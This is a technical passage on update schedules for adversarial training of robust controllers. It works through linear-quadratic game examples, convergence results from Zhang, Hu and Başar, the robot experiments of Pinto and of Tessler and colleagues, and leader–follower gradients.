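The first failing run starts at $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$ and updates the adversary first. With $K$ frozen, the adversary tries to maximise

$$c(-4.6,L)=\frac{22.16-2.0736\,L^2}{1-(0.63+0.15L)^2}.$$

The cost is 36.7 at $L=0$, 103 at $L=2$ and 513 at $L=2.4$. At $L=2.467$ the denominator reaches zero while the numerator is still about 9.5, so the cost goes to infinity. Because the cost has no maximum before that point, the adversary has no best response, and following its gradient takes it to the edge of stability. Smaller steps delay the crossing but cannot prevent it. Zhang, Hu and Başar got the same result with a step size of $10^{-10}$.

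The second run starts from the robustly stabilising $K=-6.6$. The adversary's turn now goes well. It takes up to 100 gradient steps of size 0.005 and settles at $L=-2.5606$. The trouble comes when the controller takes its turn against this frozen adversary. The charge is now

$$2.0736\times2.5606^2=13.596$$

per unit of squared deviation, so the weight on the state becomes $1+K^2-13.596=K^2-12.596$. The factor that multiplies the deviation becomes $2.7-0.384+0.45K=2.316+0.45K$, which reaches 1 at

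$$K=\frac{1-2.316}{0.45}\approx-2.924 .$$

At that edge the weight is $8.55-12.60=-4.05$. A negative weight on a deviation that hardly shrinks gives a cost that falls without bound. Calculated from the formula for $c(K,L)$, the cost falls all the way:

| $K$ | Factor with $L$ frozen | State weight | Cost | Factor without the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-6.6$ | $-0.654$ | $30.96$ | $54.1$ | $-0.27$ |
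| $-5$ | $0.066$ | $12.40$ | $12.5$ | $0.45$ |
| $-4$ | $0.516$ | $3.40$ | $4.6$ | $0.90$ |
| $-3.5$ | $0.741$ | $-0.35$ | $-0.8$ | $1.13$ |
| $-3$ | $0.966$ | $-3.60$ | $-54$ | $1.35$ |
| $-2.93$ | $0.997$ | $-4.01$ | $-775$ | $1.38$ |

So the controller follows its gradient to the edge of stability, and again infinitesimal steps get there if the turn is long enough.

The controller moves in this direction for two reasons. First, the frozen adversary pushes in proportion to the deviation, so a larger deviation increases the charge, which the controller receives as a credit. Second, the controller comes to rely on the adversary's push. At $K=-6.6$ the controller overcorrects, and the adversary pushes in the same direction, which makes the overcorrection worse. Once the controller reduces its gain, the same push helps to hold the deviation down, and by $K=-3.5$ the system is stable only with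 that push.

The credit is partly an artefact of penalising the adversary's force instead of limiting it. Under a hard limit, the adversary couldn't keep increasing its force in proportion to the deviation. The controller's reliance on the adversary is a more general problem. If the controller's cost function leaves out the credit, its best gain against the frozen adversary is about $-4.23$. The undisturbed system is then stable, but the norm is 2.2, so the next adversary can destabilise it.

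This problem differs from the overshoot of complete turns in the two-variable game. Near this saddle point, a full round of best responses multiplies the controller's error by about $-0.51$, so complete turns converge if they start close enough. From $K=-5.20$, the best controller when there is no disturbance, successive rounds give $-5.66$ and $-5.41$ and continue toward $-5.50$. From $K=-6.6$, the controller's first turn has no solution. From $K=-6.5$, both players' first turns have solutions, but the controller's turn moves $K$ to $-4.31$, outside the robustly stabilising range, and the adversary's next turn has no solution.

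The order of the turns also matters. If the controller trains first, starting from $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$, it reaches $K=-5.20$ and the later turns converge. This works because $K=-5.20$, the best controller when there is no disturbance, happens to be robustly stabilising on this system. It might not be if the adversary's disturbance were penalised less.

### One controller step at a time

Zhang, Hu and Başar propose a double loop that avoids both failures. With $L(K_n)$ as the adversary's best response to the controller $K_n$, each outer step is

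$$K_{n+1}=K_n-\eta\,\nabla_KJ(K_n,L(K_n))\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

where $J$ is the expected cost over random starting states and $\Sigma$ is the expected sum of $x_tx_t^\top$ over an episode. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the ordinary gradient into the *natural policy gradient*. With one state variable it removes a factor that grows without limit near the edge of stability, which makes it easier to choose a step size.

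The inner loop can start from any $L$ that keeps the pair stable, such as $L=0$. If $K_n$ is robustly stabilising and the adversary's steps are small enough, the inner loop stays stable and converges linearly, meaning its error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step.

The outer loop has its own limit on the step size, which keeps every new controller robustly stabilising. Let $P$ be the worst-case cost of the current controller for a starting deviation of 1. Define

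$$\tilde P=\frac{R_wP}{R_w-C^2P},$$

which is larger than $P$ because it allows for the adversary's next push. In the scalar example, these satisfy

$$P=1+K^2+(2.7+0.45K)^2\tilde P.$$

At $K=-6.6$ the numbers are $P=54.1$ and $\tilde P=131.1$, and indeed $44.56+0.0729\times131.1=54.1$. Now hold $\tilde P$ fixed and let $K$ vary. The right-hand side is a parabola with its lowest point at $K=-5.78$, and the controller's gradient step moves $K$ toward that point. The condition

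$$\eta\le\frac{1}{2(R_u+B^2\tilde P)}=\frac{1}{2\times27.5}\approx0.018$$

stops the step from going past it. At $K=-5.78$ the right-hand side is only 35.7, well below the old $P$ of 54.1. By a standard result called the Bounded Real Lemma, this inequality is enough to prove that the new controller is robustly stabilising. The old controller's worst-case cost thus certifies the new controller before the adversary has trained against it.

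The matrix version of the condition replaces $R_u+B^2\tilde P$ with the norm of $R_u+B^\top\tilde PB$, so that no direction overshoots. Taking the largest permitted step each time on the scalar system gives $-6.6$, $-5.78$, $-5.52$ and $-5.50$, already close to the saddle point. The first step starts from the same pair $(K,L)$ as the controller's turn in the second failing run and goes in the same direction, but the double loop stops after one step and lets the adversary respond.

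Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that, with exact gradients and a robustly stabilising initial controller, the controller converges to $K^*$ at a rate of $O(1/N)$ after $N$ outer steps. The step size can stay fixed at the limit calculated for the first controller. At this rate, ten times the accuracy could take ten times as many steps, although convergence is faster near the solution. The scalar run above converges faster still because, with one state variable, the largest permitted step equals a Gauss–Newton step, which also uses curvature.

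Some reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) pointed out clear limits to the guarantee in comments published with the paper. One considered the slow guaranteed rate a weakness, since the faster Gauss–Newton version needs the model. Another objected that the analysis covers only controllers that see the full state. A third noted that classical robust control can compute the answer if the system's matrices are known. The third point is correct, and it makes the algorithm more valuable as a test of training schedules than as a way to design linear controllers.

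### Repairing a bad starting point

The guarantee depends on a robustly stabilising initial controller, so choosing one is part of the schedule. When a controller stabilises the system but not robustly, Zhang, Hu and Başar lower the H-infinity norm directly before adversarial training begins. They change each entry of $K$ slightly in both directions, calculate how the norm changes, and move $K$ in the direction that lowers it. They stop once the norm is below 1.

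Starting from $K=-4.6$, Zhang, Hu and Başar used steps of $0.007$ times the estimated slope. The slope is about 1.34 at the start and falls to about 0.66 where the norm reaches 1, so the repair takes roughly 55 steps and ends near $K=-4.95$. One-to-one updates of the two policies then converged to the saddle point. In another example, the repair used noisy measurements of the norm, and all three schedules they tested converged afterwards.

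The repair requires evaluating the norm. This is a routine calculation with a model, and for a linear system the norm can also be estimated from data. Zhang, Hu and Başar leave a theoretical guarantee for the repair to future work. The norm can also have kinks, where it has no ordinary slope, although these caused no trouble in their simulations. A designer could instead start with a larger penalty $R_w$. On the scalar system, any $R_w$ above 3.64 makes $K=-4.6$ robustly stabilising.

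A nonlinear robot has no equally simple test of a starting point, but a reasonable substitute is to test the initial controller against a fresh adversary, as one would a finished controller. If the adversary makes the robot fall every time, the controller probably needs a weaker adversary or more preparation before joint training starts.

### Shorter inner loops

Zhang, Hu and Başar also tried inner loops of different lengths. Even a single adversary step per controller step worked well when the initial controller was robustly stabilising. With longer finite loops, training from such a start sometimes failed to converge, or the controller lost its robust stability along the way.

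More adversary steps are therefore not always safer. The theorem assumes the adversary has reached its best response, so its guarantee does not cover the gradient the controller gets when the adversary has moved only part of the way there.

Simultaneous updates with equal step sizes also worked from robustly stabilising starts, which surprised Zhang, Hu and Başar. Rotation might have been expected to cause trouble, as it did in the game $f=xy$. The scalar system shows why it need not. Near the saddle point, small simultaneous natural-gradient steps follow

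$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot k\\ \dot l\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-15.8&-4.6\\ 4.6&-2.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}k\\ l\end{pmatrix},$$

where $k$ and $l$ are the distances of $K$ and $L$ from their values at the saddle point. The eigenvalues are about $-13.9$ and $-4.5$. Both are negative and neither has an imaginary part, so the pair moves in without circling. The controller's own cost curves so strongly that it outweighs the coupling between the players. Simultaneous steps converge locally for step sizes up to about 0.14, far above the 0.005 used in the experiments. The calculation explains the success only on this system, and only near the solution.

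Most of the successful runs needed a robustly stabilising start, but a few worked without one. On the scalar system, $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$ is one such start. The adversary would eventually destabilise the system if the controller were frozen there, but with simultaneous steps of 0.005, $K$ enters the robustly stabilising range within ten updates, while $L$ is still only about 0.25. Other examples in the paper fail from bad starts under short turns, and exactly which starts work for simultaneous updates is an open question.

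### Making the adversary the slow player

In their earlier paper, Zhang, Yang and Başar reversed the two roles in the double loop. The controller trains to completion in the inner loop, and the adversary then takes one step. Because the game has a saddle point, its value is the same in either order. They put the controller in the inner loop because they did not know of a step size that would keep the system stable if it moved in the outer loop.

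After each step, the method projects the adversary back onto a set where $Q-L^\top R_wL$ is at least a small positive multiple of the identity matrix. This keeps the weight on the state positive, so the controller cannot diverge as it did against $L=-2.56$. The updates converge in the sense that the average squared size of the projected gradient steps shrinks as $O(1/t)$. Near the saddle point, they converge linearly.

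The projection leaves the solution unchanged only if the saddle point lies inside the set. On the scalar system it doesn't, because $1-2.0736\times0.8834^2\approx-0.62$. The projection would hold the adversary just below $L=0.69$, where the controller's best response is about $-5.44$ instead of $-5.50$. The difference is small here, but the algorithm would be solving a game with a weaker adversary. Zhang, Yang and Başar note that the projection is there mainly for the proof, and their simulations often converged without it.

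*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) removed the projection and the assumption that the weight stays positive at the saddle point. It also showed that either player can be the slow one, depending on which of two conditions the saddle point meets. The scalar system meets both. When the slow player, which the paper calls the leader, takes natural-gradient steps, convergence is sublinear overall, with an $O(1/N)$-type rate, and becomes linear in the long run. With quasi-Newton steps, which also use curvature, convergence is quadratic, so each step near the solution roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

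Bu and colleagues also explain why a training program cannot rely on the cost to detect instability. The state may grow in a direction in which the penalty and the charge cancel exactly, so the total stays finite. The adversary also gains from making the state diverge, and the controller can too when the charge exceeds the penalty. A program should therefore check the stability of the system itself. The proofs are in some doubt, because one of the NeurIPS reviewers reports a claim by Zhang, Hu and Başar that a closely related earlier paper, apparently this one, contains a technical error.

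A slow adversary makes it easier to find a starting point. Under standard assumptions the adversary can start at $L=0$, so the controller's first inner loop is an ordinary control problem with no disturbance. However, the intermediate controllers are only best responses to adversaries that may still be weak. A slow controller needs a robustly stabilising start, but every controller produced during training then has a finite worst-case cost. A slow controller therefore seems the better choice if training may stop early or takes place on a real machine.

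### Learning without the matrices

All the guarantees so far assume exact gradients, which require the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. A learner without them can change the gains slightly, run the system and estimate the gradient from the change in cost. Zhang, Yang and Başar outlined versions of their algorithms that do this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later proved that such a derivative-free method converges globally for robust control and a related risk-sensitive problem, and bounded the amount of data it needs. Noisy estimates make stability harder to maintain, because they can push a controller out of the robustly stabilising range even when the exact step would have kept it inside.

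*An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) avoids alternating updates. It estimates the unknown dynamics by regularised least squares, builds a set of models consistent with the data, and selects one for which the game has a solution. It then computes both policies for that model from a Riccati equation, so neither player trains against a frozen opponent that it could exploit. The paper proves a bound on regret, the extra cost of learning the dynamics compared with knowing them from the start. The proof assumes *persistent excitation*, meaning that the system keeps moving in enough different ways to reveal all of its dynamics. This assumption is hard to take for granted because a good controller tends to keep the system still, and the paper leaves relaxing or better justifying it to future work.

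Control researchers have also looked for ways to drop the inner loop. *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) is one example, and it cites earlier single-loop and simultaneous-update methods for linear games. These methods rely on the structure of the Riccati equation, which a neural-network policy for a walking robot does not have.

Most of the guarantees no longer hold for nonlinear systems. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games* (2025) uses linear-quadratic games to analyse policy gradients, then applies its own method to harder problems, including a basketball task in which six players learn to take up formations. The method outperformed existing multi-agent policy-gradient methods on that task. But each player has its own objective, so the result does not measure robustness against an adversary with the opposite goal.

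A linear model can describe a nonlinear machine near one operating point, and Zhang, Yang and Başar suggest that the theory may be informative there. For a robot balancing on the spot, such a model might be enough to check whether a starting controller is robustly stabilising. It is much less useful for a walking robot, because every footfall changes the dynamics abruptly and a strong push can take the robot far from the point where the model is accurate.

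## The first schedules on simulated robots: external forces and corrupted actions

Nobody can compute the saddle point for a walking robot and check whether a schedule has reached it, so researchers train many controllers under one schedule and compare them with controllers trained another way. Pinto and colleagues (2017) did this with an adversary that pushes on the robot's body. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the adversary interfere with the robot's motor commands instead.

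### Forces on the body

The 2017 algorithm starts both networks from random weights, then repeats rounds of $N_K$ controller updates followed by $N_L$ adversary updates. Both players learn by trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), an on-policy algorithm that limits how far one update may change the policy's action probabilities. This limit corresponds to a cap on the step size in the two-variable games.

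Pinto and colleagues give no values for $N_K$ and $N_L$, and neither does Pinto's README for the released code. Its example command sets only the task and the output folder, so any values must be inside the training script. This omission matters because the length of a turn determined whether the small games converged or diverged. It also makes the reported training length ambiguous. If "500 iterations" means 500 rounds and $N_K$ is above 1, the controller received more updates than the baseline it was compared with. The adversary's phases also use extra episodes that the baseline doesn't need. The paper lists no force limits either. The README for the simulated environments only shows how to set the limit, with a value of 6 on the pendulum as the example.

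The original experiments covered five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and the conference version added a sixth, the four-legged Ant. For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers from different random seeds, for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other robots. The baseline was TRPO without an adversary. The table gives the best controller's average return on each task, plus or minus one standard deviation, when tested without disturbances.

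| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Trained without adversary | Trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2D | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |
| Ant | all four feet | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 |

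The adversary raised the best return by 7 to 8 percent on HalfCheetah and Walker2D and lowered it by about 1 percent on Hopper and Swimmer. The mean return over all 50 controllers was higher with the adversary on all four robots. On Hopper and Swimmer, the gain therefore came from more runs succeeding, since the best run was no better. When Pinto and colleagues sorted the 50 controllers by return, the curves showed clear gains on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper.

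The paper claims that adversarial training improves "training stability", meaning that the outcome depends less on the random seed. It also warns that very strong forces make learning unstable, because the controller then trains on a very biased sample of situations.

The claim about the spread between seeds applies at whatever force limit the experiments used, so it is compatible with the warning about raising that limit. But Pinto and colleagues don't report returns for a range of limits, so readers can't tell how close the experiments were to the point where learning breaks down. The improvement in stability probably holds only when the limit is well chosen.

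The linear system's failure in the previous section cannot occur here in quite the same form, because episodes are finite and the forces are capped, which keeps the return finite even if the robot falls. But the controller can still come to rely on a frozen adversary's push, and a long controller phase gives it more time to do so.

### Tests of the 2017 controllers

Controllers trained with an adversary kept higher returns than the baseline when tested against a new adversary after training. This is the easiest test for them, because the new adversary pushes on the same parts of the body as the old one, and the baseline controllers had trained without any pushes. The plots sort controllers from worst to best, so the left end shows the unluckiest training runs, each tested against the one attack found for it.

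The sweeps over mass and friction are a harder test of the method, because neither quantity varied during training. The torso mass in training was 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2D. The pendulum's mass was 4.89 in training, and the test range extended to roughly fifty times that. As mass moved away from its training value, the baseline's return fell faster than that of the adversarially trained controllers, and the same happened with friction. When Pinto and colleagues varied both at once on Hopper and HalfCheetah, adversarial training gave higher returns for "most combinations".

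These results support the idea that a simulator error acts on the robot like an extra force, and so does the adversary's behaviour on Hopper. The adversary pushed horizontally to slow the robot while it was in the air, and pushed against gravity while its foot was on the ground. The upward push reduced the friction between foot and floor, which had the same effect as making the floor slippery. On the pendulum, when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have been less harmful, because the controller could have responded by slowing down.

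These figures are mainly of historical interest now that later groups have retested the algorithm alongside newer schedules.

### Interference with the motor commands

An adversary that pushes on the body needs a simulator that can apply forces, and a designer who decides where. Tessler and colleagues avoid both by letting the adversary act through the robot's own motors. The designer chooses only a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the controller proposes action $a$ and the adversary proposes action $b$, there are two ways to combine them:

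- In the *probabilistic* variant, the robot executes $a$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and $b$ with probability $\alpha$.
- In the *noisy* variant, the robot always executes the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$.

With $\alpha=0.1$, a probabilistic adversary replaces the controller's action on about 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode, while a noisy adversary's action gets a tenth of the weight at every step. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic variant to sudden shoves and the noisy variant to a steady force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot. In this simpler setup, the adversary can't push anywhere the robot has no motor, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the approach can't cover every kind of disturbance.

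The two variants look similar but lead to different games. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after the robot executes $a$ in state $s$ and both players then act optimally. In the probabilistic variant, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b).$$

Only one of the two proposed actions is executed at each step, so the controller's best action in a state does not depend on what the adversary would do in that state. The players affect each other only through the states that follow. As a result, the game has a saddle point at which both policies are deterministic, and it doesn't matter which player commits first.

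In the noisy variant the proposals mix within a single step, and the result no longer holds. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-state example in which actions lie between $-1$ and $1$ and the reward is the square of the executed action. Take $\alpha=0.1$. If the controller chooses $a=1$ first, the adversary responds with $b=-1$, the executed action is $0.8$ and the reward is $0.64$. If the adversary chooses first, its best choice is $b=0$, and the reward is $0.81$. The controller can also get $0.81$ on average when it goes first by choosing $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, because the adversary then can't predict the sign of the action. The best controller in the noisy variant may therefore have to act at random. Tessler and colleagues still train deterministic controllers for both variants, accepting that this is suboptimal for the noisy one.

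### Soft policy iteration

For the probabilistic variant, Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm with a convergence proof. It assumes finitely many states and exact calculations. Each round does the following:

1. Freeze the adversary $L_k$ and compute the controller's best response $K_k$.
2. For every state, find the action that minimises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, using the values that the current pair produces. These actions form a policy $\hat L_k$.
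3. Move the adversary part of the way: $L_{k+1}=(1-\eta)L_k+\eta\hat L_k$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1.

With $\eta=1$, the adversary switches to the new policy completely, which is ordinary policy iteration. Smaller values make the iteration *soft*.

The partial update comes from the Frank–Wolfe method, a way of optimising within a restricted set. It mixes two valid policies, so the result is always valid, whereas an ordinary gradient step on a table of probabilities can produce negative entries. Tessler and colleagues prove that $\hat L_k$ is the valid policy most closely aligned with the downhill direction. The partial update is therefore a form of gradient step, which makes the algorithm more like neural-network training than a complete switch would.

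Tessler and colleagues also expect soft updates to be less sensitive to errors. If some estimated values are wrong, a complete switch commits the adversary to actions chosen from those values, while a small $\eta$ leaves most of the old policy in place. They argue by analogy with conservative policy iteration, a single-learner method that mixes policies in the same way. They leave the error analysis for games to future work, because a small change in the adversary can cause a large change in the controller's best response, and the pair may then visit very different states from one round to the next.

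What they do prove concerns the values $V_k$ that the pair $(K_k,L_k)$ achieves. If $V^*$ is the value at the saddle point, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the norm is the largest gap over all states, then

$$\lVert V_k-V^*\rVert_\infty\le(1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\lVert V_{k-1}-V^*\rVert_\infty .$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=1$, each round is guaranteed to multiply the gap by at most $0.99$, so about 230 rounds are enough to reduce it tenfold. With $\eta=0.1$ the factor is $0.999$, and the same reduction takes about 2,300 rounds. Partial updates only slow the guaranteed progress when every calculation is exact, so any benefit they have comes when the values are estimates.

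The values converge even at $\eta=1$, although the controller trains to completion in every round. In the overshoot game, training each turn to completion led to divergence. The values converge here because the adversary makes one improvement based on the current values instead of computing a full best response. Condon's result for simple games has the same asymmetry. The proof shows that each new adversary is at least as damaging as the last, even after the controller has re-optimised against it. The return can therefore only fall toward the saddle value, so the pair cannot cycle.

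A good value for the pair does not guarantee a robust controller, because $K_k$ is a best response to one particular adversary. In this variant, however, the controller's best action depends only on the values of later states. A standard argument then shows that once those values are within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$, the controller's worst-case return is within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible. At $\gamma=0.99$ that is almost $200\varepsilon$, so the bound is useful only when the values are very accurate.

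The proof does not apply to the noisy variant, where the adversary's best action depends on what the controller does in the same step. Step 2 would then have to solve a small min–max problem in every state, which a single gradient calculation can't do.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, extended the work on the probabilistic variant and stopped alternating between the two players' updates. They argue that the 2019 algorithm is unsuitable when the rewards and transition probabilities are unknown, because it needs a solver for both players' best responses. Their algorithm learns a model from experience and keeps two estimates of the return, an optimistic one for choosing the controller's actions and a pessimistic one for choosing the adversary's. After each episode, it recalculates both policies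 backwards from the final step, using a finite-horizon version of the equation for $V(s)$. With high probability, the gap between the estimates bounds how far the current controller is from optimal.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the method needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this beyond those factors, because ordinary reinforcement learning, the special case $\alpha=0$, already needs that many episodes. So for small, finite problems of this kind, robustness adds little to the number of episodes needed, and nobody has to choose a schedule. But the method stores a table entry for every state and action, so it can't be used on a robot with continuous joint angles.

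### The update ratio on robots

For robots, Tessler and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and adapted DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy algorithm that uses a critic's slope to determine how to change each action to raise the return. The controller and the adversary share one critic. The controller can't be trained to its best response in every round, so it takes $N$ gradient steps and then the adversary takes one.

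They tried $N=2$, 5, 10 and 20 on Hopper and chose an update ratio of 10:1 for the probabilistic variant. For the noisy variant they chose 1:1, although 1 is missing from their list of tested values. According to the paper's text, the controller gets the extra updates, but the printed pseudocode places the adversary's update inside the loop that runs $N$ times, which, read literally, would update both players equally often. This discrepancy may be one reason later papers describe the ratio in different ways.

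This is the opposite of the advice from the two-variable games, where the adversary takes larger or more frequent steps so that it can track its best response. Tessler and colleagues follow their own theory, in which the adversary is the slow player. This is justified in the probabilistic variant because the saddle point is the same whichever player commits first. It is harder to justify in the noisy variant when the controller is deterministic. A controller that always responds to the adversary trains for the easier game, which has value $0.81$ in the example above, but faces the harder one after deployment.

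They also reversed the ratio, so that the adversary took several steps for each controller step. In theory, this should not change the result for the probabilistic variant, but the controllers got worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest either that the controller received fewer updates, because the total number of training steps was fixed, or that the stronger adversary drove training quickly into a poor solution. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the controller gets ten of every eleven updates at 10:1 and only one at 1:10. A fair comparison would have to give it the same number of updates in both cases.

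### What the ablations found

The main ablation used Hopper, with five random seeds per setting and 100 test episodes per controller. The test used robot masses that did not occur in training and included no adversary. Besides the ratio, Tessler and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and compared exploration with no added noise, with noise on the actions, and with noise on the network's weights.

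The probabilistic variant's returns were highest with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and fell on either side. The noisy variant often did about as well, but its returns showed no clear pattern, and slight changes in the settings could change them radically. This difference fits the theory, which covers only the probabilistic variant. However, the experiments used only five seeds, and Pinto and colleagues had found large differences among 50 seeds on the same task.

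Tessler and colleagues then applied the settings they had chosen on Hopper, with $\alpha=0.1$ for both variants, to other MuJoCo robots without further tuning. On most of them, both variants beat ordinary DDPG, with and without test-time disturbances. On InvertedPendulum, the probabilistic variant did worse than its non-robust counterpart. They suggest that these settings may not suit a pendulum, or that an adversary with $\alpha=0.1$ may be too strong for a task in which a few bad actions make the pole fall.

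The disturbances in these tests were random actions and altered masses. Nobody trained a fresh adversary against the frozen controllers, so the results show that the controllers did well on average under random disturbances but give little information about worst-case return. The 2017 evaluation was more demanding in this respect.

### Schedule or noise

Both papers report higher returns on some tasks even when nothing disturbs the robot during the test, which robustness alone doesn't explain. An adversary also makes the training data more varied, and this may help a controller find better behaviour whether or not the disturbances are well aimed.

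The results of Tessler and colleagues give this explanation some weight. On Hopper, the probabilistic variant beat the baseline with no exploration noise at all, and they conclude that the adversary itself supplied enough. Their update rule shows two routes by which it can affect the controller. First, its actions lead the robot into states that it would otherwise not visit. Second, they change what the critic learns. In the probabilistic variant, the critic's target after a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$ is

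$$r+\gamma\bigl[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',K(s'))+\alpha\,Q(s',L(s'))\bigr],$$

so a state from which one bad action leads to a fall receives a lower value. The controller's own update is otherwise the ordinary DDPG update, scaled by $1-\alpha$.

Tessler and colleagues tested the routes separately by letting the controller act alone during data collection while keeping the adversary in the updates. The noisy variant kept most of its improvement, and including the adversary in data collection added only a little stability. The probabilistic variant needed the adversary in both data collection and the updates to improve. So varied data isn't the whole explanation in either case. But the experiment doesn't show that the adversary has to be learned. If $L(s')$ were a random action, the critic would still assign lower values to precarious states, and the data would still be varied. The ablations don't include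 a controller trained this way, although it would be an obvious competitor on a test that replaces actions at random.

The 2017 comparison has the same gap. Pinto and colleagues argue that a random or fixed adversary would be a poor substitute for a learned one, but their only baseline had no adversary. Random pushes of the same maximum size might have produced some or all of the gain in the mass and friction sweeps.

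The workshop paper *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021) trains soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, in three ways: alone, with an adversary and with noise. It plots return against body mass for each. The paper claims that the adversarial version is more robust to realistic changes. It also reports that simple linear adversaries can outperform adversaries that exploit the controller's gradients, so giving the adversary more information about the controller does not necessarily improve training.

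Isolating the effect of the schedule requires runs that differ only in the order and length of the turns, with the same force limit or $\alpha$, the same number of episodes and the same number of controller updates. Even a random-disturbance baseline would not provide this comparison. Pinto and colleagues report only one schedule and do not state its length. Tessler and colleagues varied the ratio of controller updates to adversary updates, but the test that reversed the ratio, which changed the schedule most, also changed the number of controller updates.

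## Controllers that anticipate the adversary's reaction

In nearly every schedule so far, the controller computes its gradient as if the adversary were fixed, and the schedule has to compensate, usually with more or larger adversary steps. The controller can instead predict how the adversary will react and include that prediction in its gradient. The result is called the leader–follower or Stackelberg gradient, after the solution in which the controller commits first and the adversary responds.

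### Differentiating through the best response

Let $K$ and $L$ now stand for the weights of the two networks. The controller maximises the return $J(K,L)$, and the adversary maximises some objective $F(K,L)$. In a zero-sum game $F=-J$, but the derivation works for any smooth $F$. At the adversary's best response $r(K)$, the slope of $F$ in the adversary's weights is zero:

$$\nabla_L F(K,r(K))=0 .$$

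This holds for every $K$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $K$ is also zero. With subscripts for second derivatives,

$$F_{LK}+F_{LL}\,r'(K)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r'(K)=-F_{LL}^{-1}F_{LK}.$$

The implicit function theorem guarantees that $r$ exists and is differentiable near such a point, provided that $F_{LL}$ is invertible. The chain rule then gives the total derivative of the return:

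$$\frac{dJ}{dK}=\nabla_KJ-F_{KL}F_{LL}^{-1}\nabla_LJ .$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second is the effect of the adversary's reaction and contains the inverse of the adversary's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

The game $J=x^2-5xy+y^2$, whose ordinary slope in $x$ is $2x-5y$, makes a quick check. The total derivative is

$$2x-5y+\tfrac52(2y-5x)=-10.5x .$$

The $y$ terms cancel, so the controller gets the slope of its worst-case return wherever the adversary is. Simultaneous steps of equal size now converge if they are smaller than about 0.19, whereas with ordinary gradients they spiral outward at any size.

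In a zero-sum game, $\nabla_LJ$ is zero once the adversary reaches its best response, so the second term vanishes and a double loop can omit it. Before then, to first order, the term corrects the controller's gradient to what it would be after the adversary took one Newton step, which is a jump to the optimum predicted from the local slope and curvature. The method thus replaces an inner loop with one calculated step.

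The prediction's accuracy depends on the local curvature of $J$ in the adversary's weights. Where $J$ curves downward, the predicted jump goes to a maximum of the return, even though the adversary is trying to lower it. The formula also fails to predict abrupt switches from one attack to another.

The Hessian also requires a lot of computation. A small adversary network for Walker2D, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has 5,572 weights, so its Hessian has about 31 million entries. According to Huang and colleagues, the computation needed to form the Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights, and inverting it takes even more. Approximate solvers such as the conjugate gradient method can reduce this computation, but they left those to future work. Sampling noise is another problem, because inverting an unbiased estimate of the Hessian generally gives a biased estimate of its inverse.

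Huang and colleagues stabilise the inverse by replacing $-F_{LL}$ with $-F_{LL}+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. This damping is necessary in the game with cost $xy$, where the second derivative in $y$ is zero and has no inverse. With $\lambda=1$ and steps of 0.1, simultaneous updates shrink the distance from the solution by about 5 percent per step in the long run, instead of circling outward. Too much damping removes the benefit. In the quadratic game with $y=0$, the controller's slope is $-10.5x$ without damping and zero at $\lambda=10.5$. For larger $\lambda$ the slope is positive, and the controller again moves away from the solution.

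When $\lambda$ is large, the update is close to *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), an older method in which a learner anticipates one ordinary gradient step by its opponent. The size of the anticipated step corresponds to $1/\lambda$, so as $\lambda$ grows further, the step shrinks toward zero and the update approaches the ordinary policy gradient.

### An adversary that leaves the task solvable

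Huang and colleagues changed the adversary's objective as well as the controller's update. A zero-sum adversary gains most by making the task impossible, and a controller learns nothing from an impossible task. They therefore train a third policy, the *oracle*, to do the task as well as it can under the current adversary. If $V^*(L)$ is the best return that any policy can reach against adversary $L$, the adversary maximises

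$$F(K,L)=-\alpha\,J(K,L)+(1-\alpha)\,V^*(L),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

with the oracle's return as an estimate of $V^*$.

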